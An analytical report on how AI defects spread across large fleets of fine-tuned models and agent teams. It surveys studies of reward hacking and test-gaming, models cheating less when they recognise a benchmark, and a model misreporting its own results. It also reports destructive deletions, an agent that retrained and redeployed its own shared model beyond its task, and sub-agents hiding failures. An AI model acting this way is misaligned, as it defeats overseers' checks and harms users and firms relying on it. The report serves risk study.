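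A model's training seems to affect whether it cheats at least as much as its ability does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks with opportunities to skip steps or find the answers in nearby files. The share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and original training as R1-Zero, cheated in 0.6 percent of runs. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mostly on examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

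Figures released in December 2026 are hard to reconcile with a simple rise in cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It counts both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or oversteps a boundary. In an example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with further results from the same test, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

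| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models available cheated least, so ability doesn't make cheating inevitable. But the table compares models rather than years, so it can't establish a trend by itself. Some separate evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI, which reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the models and the test were OpenAI's own.

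Other 2026 results look much worse, though most involve older models or more tempting conditions. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 22 models passed an average of 41.5 percent of a set of hacking challenges but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Strict instructions that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The BaitBench warning, which required agents to judge which statistical methods were legitimate, had a far smaller effect. In November, Vaid (2026) reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that 33 percent of agents cheated in their first round after learning that any work that passed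 the visible tests would be accepted. Some of them may have taken this as permission to cheat.

A more serious doubt is whether the newest models behave as well when they aren't being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the behaviour of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They support the optimistic view in one respect, since Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line. But they also suggest that a test the model can recognise will understate how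 often it cheats elsewhere.

The two views are easier to compare if the share of products that reach users with an undetected cheat is written as

f × u × m

where f is the chance that the agent finds a shortcut, u the chance that it uses one it has found, and m the chance that the pipeline's checks miss it. Suppose a weak agent finds a shortcut in 20 percent of tasks and uses it half the time, and the checks miss 20 percent of the cases. A stronger one finds a shortcut in 80 percent of tasks and uses it only 5 percent of the time, but hides its work well enough that the checks miss half. The stronger agent cheats in 4 percent of tasks, compared with 10 percent for the weaker one, but in both cases 2 percent of products go out with an undetected cheat. For the firm, that is 200 of 10,000.

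These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that the checks will miss more. When peralice's grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to reach. A low cheating rate on easy tasks may therefore not hold for the harder tasks in a firm's catalogue.

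A firm that buys its agents from a developer can't retrain them to change u, but it can reduce f. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent found the answers in a folder that belonged to the grading software. When the folder was made inaccessible, the same agent solved the task properly. Such changes cut cheating by 87.7 percent, or 5.7 percentage points, without lowering the rate of successful work. They wouldn't help with the shortcuts in BaitBench, which are part of the data. To deal with those, the firm would have to set aside some customers' emails before the agent starts and test the finished sorter only on them.

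## How a defect passes from one model to many

A defect in something that many products share can spoil all of them, even if every agent followed the rules, whereas a cheat that slips past the checks spoils only one. If each of the back-office firm's 10,000 models independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious defect, the firm should expect 10 defective models, give or take 3.

Now suppose the defects come from the teachers instead. Each of the 50 families has one teacher, with a 0.1 percent chance of a defect that spoils all 200 of its students. The average is still 10 defective models, since 50 × 0.001 × 200 = 10. But there is a 95 percent chance that no teacher or student is defective, and a 5 percent chance that at least 200 students are defective.

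The variance of the number of defects is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)r]

where N is the number of products, p is the chance that any one of them is defective, m is the size of a family, and r is the correlation between defects in two members of the same family. Np(1 − p) is the variance for independent defects. The rest comes from each product's m − 1 relatives. The formula assumes that products in different families are unrelated.

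When defects are rare and a defective teacher passes its defect to a share s of its students, r is almost equal to s. The table keeps the average at 10 defects, so teachers are defective more often in the rows where a defective teacher passes its defect to fewer students.

| Share of students that inherit the defect | Chance that a given teacher is defective | Chance of at least one defective teacher | Average defects per defective teacher | Standard deviation of the total |
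|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 5% | 200 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 10% | 100 | 32 |
| 10% | 1% | 39% | 20 | 14 |
| Independent defects | n/a | n/a | n/a | 3 |

Even when only a tenth of the students inherit the defect, the total varies more than four times as much as it would if defects were independent. If all 10,000 products inherit from one base model, or one hypernetwork writes all their adapters, then all the products belong to the same family.

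A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the process is safe. With full inheritance, the firm could rebuild its catalogue 20 times with new teachers and still have a 37 percent chance of never using a defective one.

The objective template is the most predictable route, because every product in a family gets the template's omissions. Inheritance through a teacher model, shared data or a base model is less certain, so researchers have had to measure it.

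### What students pick up from a teacher

A student model copies its teacher's mistakes on the task. It can also pick up traits that have no apparent connection to its training data, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything else. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent. The preference passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

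*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour in a particular way. Telling a teacher model to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and training a student model on the teacher's output pushes the student's activations in the same direction. That direction may not mean anything in a model built on a different base model.

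Traits more worrying than a love of owls can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win was to tamper with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and for none of the others. An auditor who didn't try prompts with women's names would have missed the trait.

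Both students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), which gave them more to learn from than text alone. When the researchers repeated the French experiment with only text, the trait appeared more weakly and needed 50 times as much data. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen and don't estimate how often it happens in production.

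Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect depended on the width of the adapter's thin tables, usually peaking at a moderate width, and that it disappeared when training changed all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. These limits are less reassuring for pipelines than for most users of language models, because pipelines often train adapters and a finished product may always run with the prompt it was trained on.

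Transfer is weaker when the teacher and student have different base models, but it doesn't always stop. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on the lists named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found transfer between small models of different sizes and architectures when the students trained on the teacher's probabilities.

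Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained models on answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions, which is much closer to what a pipeline does than training on number lists. They first trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that served an operational goal, and another copy to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained student models with different base models on those answers, then gave the students new management dilemmas. The table shows the percentage of dilemmas in which each student avoided the harmful option.

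| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The students' scores on new science questions did not reveal the defect. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher scored 57.9 percent and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher scored 56.0, so a pipeline that kept the higher scorer would have kept the more dangerous model. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, whose three Granite students barely differed. A teacher's attitude to risk also did not consistently affect whether its students refused harmful requests.

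Unsafe behavior can also pass between agents. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files, and the researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

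Some of that increase came from distillation, which taught students to act at once rather than investigate. Students of a control teacher that had learned reversible actions had a rate of 6.9 percent. The difference remained when the agents could investigate before acting and their tools actually worked. In that version, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of runs, compared with 11.2 percent for the control student and 6.4 percent for the original model.

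The three repeats of the first test gave rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent, so a firm that tested a single student could badly misjudge the others. Students nearly always obeyed an explicit ban on destruction. A refund sorter that can only output three labels cannot delete a file, whatever its teacher was like. The danger is greater for the firm's agents, which have tools and often have to decide what to do when their instructions don't specify it.

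### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Shared training data can also cause problems well outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. These answers largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result.

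On one account, the model treats its fine-tuning data as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and an author who quietly plants security holes is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account. It found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data used the same small set of directions in the model's activations, and that these directions existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

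The weakness seems to lie partly in the base model, so every product made from that model can inherit it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and found that three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment were in the same places in all of them. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.) In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly. A firm might therefore be able to choose test questions for a whole family of models by examining their base model.

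One set of questions won't suit every kind of bad data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. So training a model on bad refund advice might harm its advice about invoices more than its summaries of refund emails.

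It is less clear how many models are at risk. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work that found the effect across model families and sizes, even with adapters of width 1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from the DeepSeek and Qwen families and with more than 200 billion weights. Both findings can be right, because an effect may appear in many models but be consistent in only a few. If the effect is consistent only in very large models, the firm's small sorters are fairly safe, but the large models used to train them may still be at risk.

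*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90 percent of task performance. But a pipeline that keeps only the highest-scoring version would reject the early one for its lower score. To benefit from early stopping, the pipeline would have to test the versions saved during training for misalignment as well as accuracy.

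### When harmless training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests without giving it broader bad intentions, even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model then fulfilled over 30 percent of harmful test requests, up from about 5 percent.

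Training meant to improve safety can make models less safe. Tang and Yen fine-tuned the students of both their harm-accepting teacher and the unmodified one on example answers from a safety dataset. Among the students of the unmodified teacher, the success rate of a set of harmful requests rose from 21 to 60 percent for Qwen and from 9 to 64.5 percent for Granite. Both students also avoided harm much less often in the management dilemmas. Their accuracy on science questions fell by at least 13 points, so an ordinary capability test would have shown a problem in this case, but it wouldn't have revealed the loss of safety.

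The training method mattered a great deal. When the researchers used matched prompts from the same dataset but trained the students to prefer better answers over worse ones, the students complied with harmful requests less often and their science accuracy barely changed.

A shared training recipe can pass a defect to many models. A pipeline that fine-tunes 10,000 models with one recipe may make most of them less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if their clients' data have nothing in common. Testing refusals in a few of the models before and after training would detect a loss that widespread. A test of whether a model sorts refunds correctly probably wouldn't, because it contains no harmful requests.

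### An agent that retrained its own model

In the earlier cases, a person or pipeline set out to train the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an agent that decided to do the training itself. Irregular hosted two copies of an open-weights model, both loaded from the same weights file. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent maintained.

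The application translated plain-language requests, such as adding a column that shows each rating minus 1.09, into queries in kelp, a language Irregular had invented. The model had never seen kelp, and the application scored 0 percent on the test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment.

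The agent traced the application's errors to the shared model, fine-tuned that model, and replaced the old version with the new one. From then on, the new version ran both the application and every later copy of the agent.

This was easy because the agent had access to the application's code, local evaluation tools, training software, the model's weights and the deployment path. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. A company that doesn't give coding agents access to its weights and deployment path would not face this particular problem.

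Retraining also had effects beyond the repair. Irregular showed that the new version could memorise sensitive information during training and repeat it later, even when it no longer had access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model. Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering actions, yet together they can make a lasting change that nobody separately approved.

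The back-office firm might run 10,000 adapters on one hosted base model. If an agent replaced that model to fix the invoice checkers, the refund sorters would keep their old adapters but run on new base weights. Their release scores would no longer apply, and the firm would have no reason to test them again unless it knew about the replacement.

### Small losses over repeated updates

An agent that keeps changing itself can lose its safeguards gradually. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) examines agents that improve by updating their weights, memories, tools or workflows. One coding agent stored records of its past work and consulted them on later tasks. After building up this memory, it refused about 54 percent of harmful coding requests, down from about 99 percent. Its weights had not changed, so checking that the model file was still the approved one would not have detected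 the drop in refusals.

Models can now modify themselves more directly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its own weights, and tests that model on a damaged copy of itself. A pipeline that checked only an edited model's accuracy wouldn't detect it if the edit also made the model stop refusing some requests.

Reviewers can easily approve a series of small losses that add up to a large one. Suppose each update preserves 99 percent of a model's remaining refusals, and a reviewer compares each version only with the previous one. Each update looks acceptable, but after 50 updates the model has only about 60 percent of its original refusals. Comparing each version with the first one that people approved would expose the drift. Pioneer Agent avoids one source of drift by starting each new training run from the base model, though it still reuses some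 of the old training data.

### Whether filtering or varied teachers can break the chain

Filtering the training data works against defects that are visible in individual examples, such as wrong labels or leaked test answers, but it has worked much less well against a teacher's habits. Dang and colleagues supplemented their keyword filter with a language-model auditor, which had flagged five out of five destructive plans that contained none of the filtered words. The auditor removed only one of 1,200 training plans. The students' average rate of destructive first actions was 35.5 percent before the auditor was added and 41.8 percent afterwards. Results varied so much between repeats that the increase means little, but there was no sign of improvement.

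Filtering might even create a signal. The keyword filter removed 39 to 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the selection of tasks that remained may have given the student information that no single plan contained. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models when the filter kept most of the data. Dang and colleagues could not determine how the habit was transmitted.

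Rewriting the teacher's answers didn't remove its influence either. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the answers, and in every combination they tested, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting one. They had more success when training ignored the words at which the two teachers' predictions differed, about 2 percent of the text. This narrowed the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. To find such words, a firm would need a second version of its teacher that differs in the relevant trait, and it may not know which trait that is.

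In some kinds of distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, so there is no teacher's text to filter. Tang and Yen found that the teacher's attitude to harm still passed to both students they tried, although the gap was smaller, at 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found the same kind of transfer for emergent misalignment.

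Training after distillation helped more. The preference training that had reduced compliance with harmful requests also made the students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious. For Qwen, they avoided harm in 39.3 percent of dilemmas, up from 31.0 percent, and for Granite in 65.5 percent, up from 28.1 percent. But after the same training, students of the unmodified teacher still avoided harm more often, in 52.1 percent of dilemmas for Qwen and 72.5 percent for Granite.

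Another proposal is to use several teachers. In a small digit-recognition experiment, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) measured how much a student learned through a teacher's auxiliary outputs. The student reached 64.3 percent accuracy with one teacher, 34.8 percent with two independently initialised teachers, and 19.8 percent with five. The teachers' hidden signals interfered with one another. The result is promising, but the networks were far simpler than language models, and teachers fine-tuned from the same base might not interfere in this way. In the closest evidence from language models, Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's, which made students more cautious without a significant loss of accuracy.

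A firm could also give different students different teachers. If four teachers each taught 50 of the 200 refund sorters, and the firm did the same for every other family, one bad teacher would spoil 50 products instead of 200. The average would still be 10 defects, but the standard deviation would fall from 45 to 22. The chance of having at least one bad teacher would rise from 5 to 18 percent, because the firm would now have 200 teachers. This also assumes that the teachers' defects are independent, which is doubtful if they share a base model or learned from the same data.

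Since inspecting the data can miss a teacher's habits, Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teachers and students behave in ambiguous situations. Testing only the teachers costs much less than testing every product because there are so few of them. At the earlier rate of $75 per model for half an hour of an engineer's time, examining 50 teachers would cost $3,750, compared with $750,000 for all 10,000 products. However, fine-tuning can weaken a student's refusals even if its teacher is sound.

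## How errors grow when agents create and instruct other agents

Errors can also pass between agents whose weights never change, because any mistake in an orchestrator's task message or a sub-agent's report becomes part of the next agent's input. How fast these mistakes build up depends on which agents instruct which, and whether anything checks each agent's work before the next agent uses it.

### Chains, teams and spawning

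In a chain, each step uses the result of the one before, and the task succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability

pⁿ

If each step in a chain works 99 percent of the time, 100 steps in a row all succeed only 37 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent would require each step to work about 99.9 percent of the time. This calculation underestimates success when agents notice and fix their own mistakes. If a check after every step repairs 80 percent of errors, the failure rate per step drops from 1 to 0.2 percent, and the whole chain succeeds 82 percent of the time.

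In a parallel team, several workers do separate parts of a job at once and the software joins their results. With no checker, the chance that at least one of n workers makes an error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is each worker's chance of an error. If e is 5 percent, the result is 23 percent for 5 workers, 64 percent for 20 and 99.4 percent for 100. Whether this matters depends on the job. If 100 workers each decide six of a client's 600 disputed refunds, one bad worker spoils at most six decisions, and the expected share of bad workers stays at 5 percent however large the team gets. If all 100 contribute figures to a single total, one error makes the total wrong. Extra workers can even help. When three of them answer the same yes-or-no question and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 0.7 percent, provided their mistakes are independent.

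Spawning works like an infection. A defective agent creates sub-agents, some of which inherit the defect and pass it to sub-agents of their own. On average, each defective agent produces

R = k × h

defective children, where k is the number of children per agent and h is the chance that a child inherits the defect and no check catches it. With 5 children and a 30 percent chance, R is 1.5 and the defect grows with every layer. With a 15 percent chance, R is 0.75, and one defect leads to 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 defective agents on average, counting the first.

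| Layers below the first defective agent | Defective agents if R = 1.5 | Defective agents if R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 171 | 3.8 |
| No limit | Grows without bound | 4 |

A modest improvement in checking can bring R, the average number of defective children each defective agent creates, from above 1 to below 1. Suppose each agent creates five children, and 60 percent of a defective agent's children would inherit the defect if nothing checked them. A check that catches half of these cases gives an R of 1.5, and one that catches three-quarters gives 0.75. A cap on depth, such as Claude Code's default of three layers, limits the damage even when R is above 1.

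Individual defects vary a lot from these averages by chance. At an R of 1.5, about 32 percent still die out by themselves, so a firm that has seen a few die out can't conclude that its system is safe.

The formula also assumes that each child receives the error from only one parent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a similar threshold for agents that exchange messages, where several agents may repeat the same error to another agent. It finds that the effects of these repeated mentions compound. Real mistakes are too sporadic to measure consistently, so the experiments used a planted, marked error and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In chain workflows, this share rose step by step as the error passed down the chain.

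### What happens when agents work in teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget. In an independent team, three agents worked alone and the software simply joined their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned work to three agents and reviewed their results. In a decentralised team, agents debated as equals in rounds. A hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some discussion between workers.

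The study is best known for its error amplification factors, which are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. It is tempting to conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. That would be impossible, because the single agents already failed 53 percent of the tasks. The current text of the study defines two different factors. The task-level one is

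A_task = E_team / E_single

where E is the share of tasks failed, and it comes to only about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures cause.

The study's other results also suggest much smaller differences in quality. On average, independent teams failed 63.0 percent of tasks, single agents 53.4 percent and centralised teams 53.7 percent. Teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, so a team with a factor of 4.4 can still make fewer mistakes in its answers than a single agent. The trace-level factor had no statistically significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares 17.2 and 4.4 with a ratio of failure probabilities from a model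 of a parallel team, but such a ratio corresponds to the task-level factor.

Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, and that average conceals very large gains and losses.

| Benchmark | Success of a single agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
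| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory filings while another studied the news and a third looked at operations. In the planning tasks, each move depended on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and finish crafting the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did necessary work. Since the computing budget was fixed, messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could use for reasoning.

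Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the corresponding term in their model is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when they allow for having only six benchmarks. Their finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better remains significant, but it is unsurprising. The rule has some separate support, since it was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. Under this rule, the back-office firm should not split a refund decision that one agent already gets right 90 percent of the time.

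### Failures that begin with the specification

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used 150 logs to define 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents. They then applied this taxonomy, called MAST, to 1,642 logs from seven popular agent frameworks. System design and poor specification accounted for 44.2 percent of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3 percent, and weak verification for 23.5 percent. Misalignment here means that agents work at cross purposes, for instance by ignoring each other's input or withholding information.

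The 44.2 percent figure is an imperfect measure of the harm that vague instructions do. It includes failures in which agents repeat steps, lose the conversation history or disobey their specification, which a clearer specification wouldn't necessarily prevent. It also leaves out failures to ask for clarification, because MAST classifies those as misalignment. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often the systems failed.

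Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends their classification of failures to agents that each keep a private context, as most sub-agents do. These agents can't lose a conversation history they never shared, but the paper's taxonomy includes "scope distortion", a sharper version of disobeying the task specification, and "delegation without integration", which is close to ignoring another agent's input.

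### What gets lost when an agent delegates

A program that calls another program usually has to supply specific fields in a set format. An orchestrator's task message to another agent has no such format. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a correct specification therefore depends on how well the orchestrator words the message. The orchestrator may pass on the original task unchanged, but *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) notes that it may also shorten or reword the task.

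Small losses in this rewording compound like errors in a chain. Suppose a refund task has four constraints, such as a spending limit and a rule that hard cases go to staff, and each constraint has a 95 percent chance of surviving each handoff. The chance that all four survive three handoffs is only 54 percent (0.95¹²).

Rules specific to one client may be most at risk. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested a single agent whose software compressed a long conversation into a summary, which is much like writing a task message. After compression, violations of a rule against emailing people outside the organisation rose by 62 points, and those of an English-only rule rose by 67. Models mostly still followed rules against things they often refuse to do anyway, such as leaking passwords. A model has no general reason to send hard refund cases to staff, so it probably won't if the summary drops the rule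 telling it to.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports that several studies from 2026 found that constraints get lost when agents divide up work, even without an attacker. It also warns that digital signatures don't solve the problem, because a signature can prove who sent an instruction, but an orchestrator can sign one that has already lost a requirement. In the work it reviews, a more promising remedy was to carry constraints in a separate channel, which restored rules that compression had dropped. A firm can do something similar by putting its rules in a file that every sub-agent loads. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), for example, the orchestrator can attach read-only notes to a sub-agent's task, including a list of statements already known to be false.

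Delegation can also change the question. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on looking up simple facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Either one agent searched the web for everything, or an orchestrator without web access sent items to sub-agents that ran on the same model. Some facts dated from before the models' training data ended and others from afterwards.

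| Arrangement | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no web search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

The teams lost even though each sub-agent had its own allowance of searches and together they could make more than the single agent could. A common problem was that orchestrators added guessed details to their instructions. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of the song of that name. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. This answer would have passed a check against the sub-agent's instructions, so only comparing it with the user's original request would have exposed the mistake. When GPT-5 delegated a question about a new book and specified what kind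 of work it was, it was right only 4 to 6 percent of the time.

Sub-agents also tended not to report their failures to the orchestrator. In one case, a sub-agent didn't mention that a website had blocked it, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block. After a blocked page, single agents still answered about 73 percent of items correctly, compared with 54 percent for teams that had to delegate. Some of this gap may arise because single agents and teams hit blocked pages on different items. Telling sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

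### Whether stronger models or a supervisor solve the problem

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these failures won't disappear as models improve. They claim that safety depends on interaction topology, meaning which agents see one another's work and in what order, and that larger models make the problem worse because later agents defer to the first confident judgement.

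The researchers tested this on 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents with fixed roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, judged each application. In one arrangement, the agents worked in sequence, each reading the earlier opinions, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders. In the other, they worked separately and a judge model combined their views.

| Measure | Llama, 3 billion weights | Llama, 70 billion weights |
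|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rate between the most and least generous orders | 59.0 points | 21.7 points |
| Agreement among agents in sequence | about 90% | over 99.9% |
| Errors corrected by later agents | 20% | under 0.1% |
| Approval of low-credit applicants by the parallel team | 95% | 75% |
| Approval of high-credit applicants by the parallel team | 100% | 90% |

The results support only part of the argument. Speaking order mattered a great deal for both models, and a 21.7-point shift in loan decisions because of who spoke first would give a client good reason to complain. But the effect was nearly two-thirds smaller in the larger model, which contradicts Bajaj and colleagues' claim that it doesn't shrink with scale. The small model's parallel team also approved almost everyone, unlike the larger model's.

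The best evidence for their view is the near-total agreement among the large model's agents. Four copies of one model might agree partly because they read an application in the same way, but this can't fully explain the result, since the order of the agents also changed the outcome. An auditor who counted four approvals as four separate opinions would therefore be too confident. The experiment used older open models and one artificial task, so it can't establish how newer models behave.

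Other evidence on stronger models is mixed. In Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was the best single agent but also lost the most from delegation. Its accuracy on recent growth figures fell from 89 to 35 percent when it had to delegate, while the much weaker Qwen model did better when it had to delegate in six of eight conditions. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every arrangement. In their web research tests of three newer models, the best team beat the single agent by 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and by about 40 percent for two Gemini 3 models. With both Gemini models, even independent teams beat a single agent. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

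A supervising agent catches some errors and introduces others. Suppose five workers each have a 5 percent chance of making an error that spoils the job. Without a supervisor, the job fails about 23 percent of the time. A supervisor that catches 80 percent of the errors cuts this to about 5 percent. But if the supervisor also has a 5 percent chance of giving everyone the wrong instructions, the failure rate rises to nearly 10 percent, and about half of those failures come from the supervisor's instructions. Adding workers or reviewing their output more strictly won't prevent the failures the supervisor causes.

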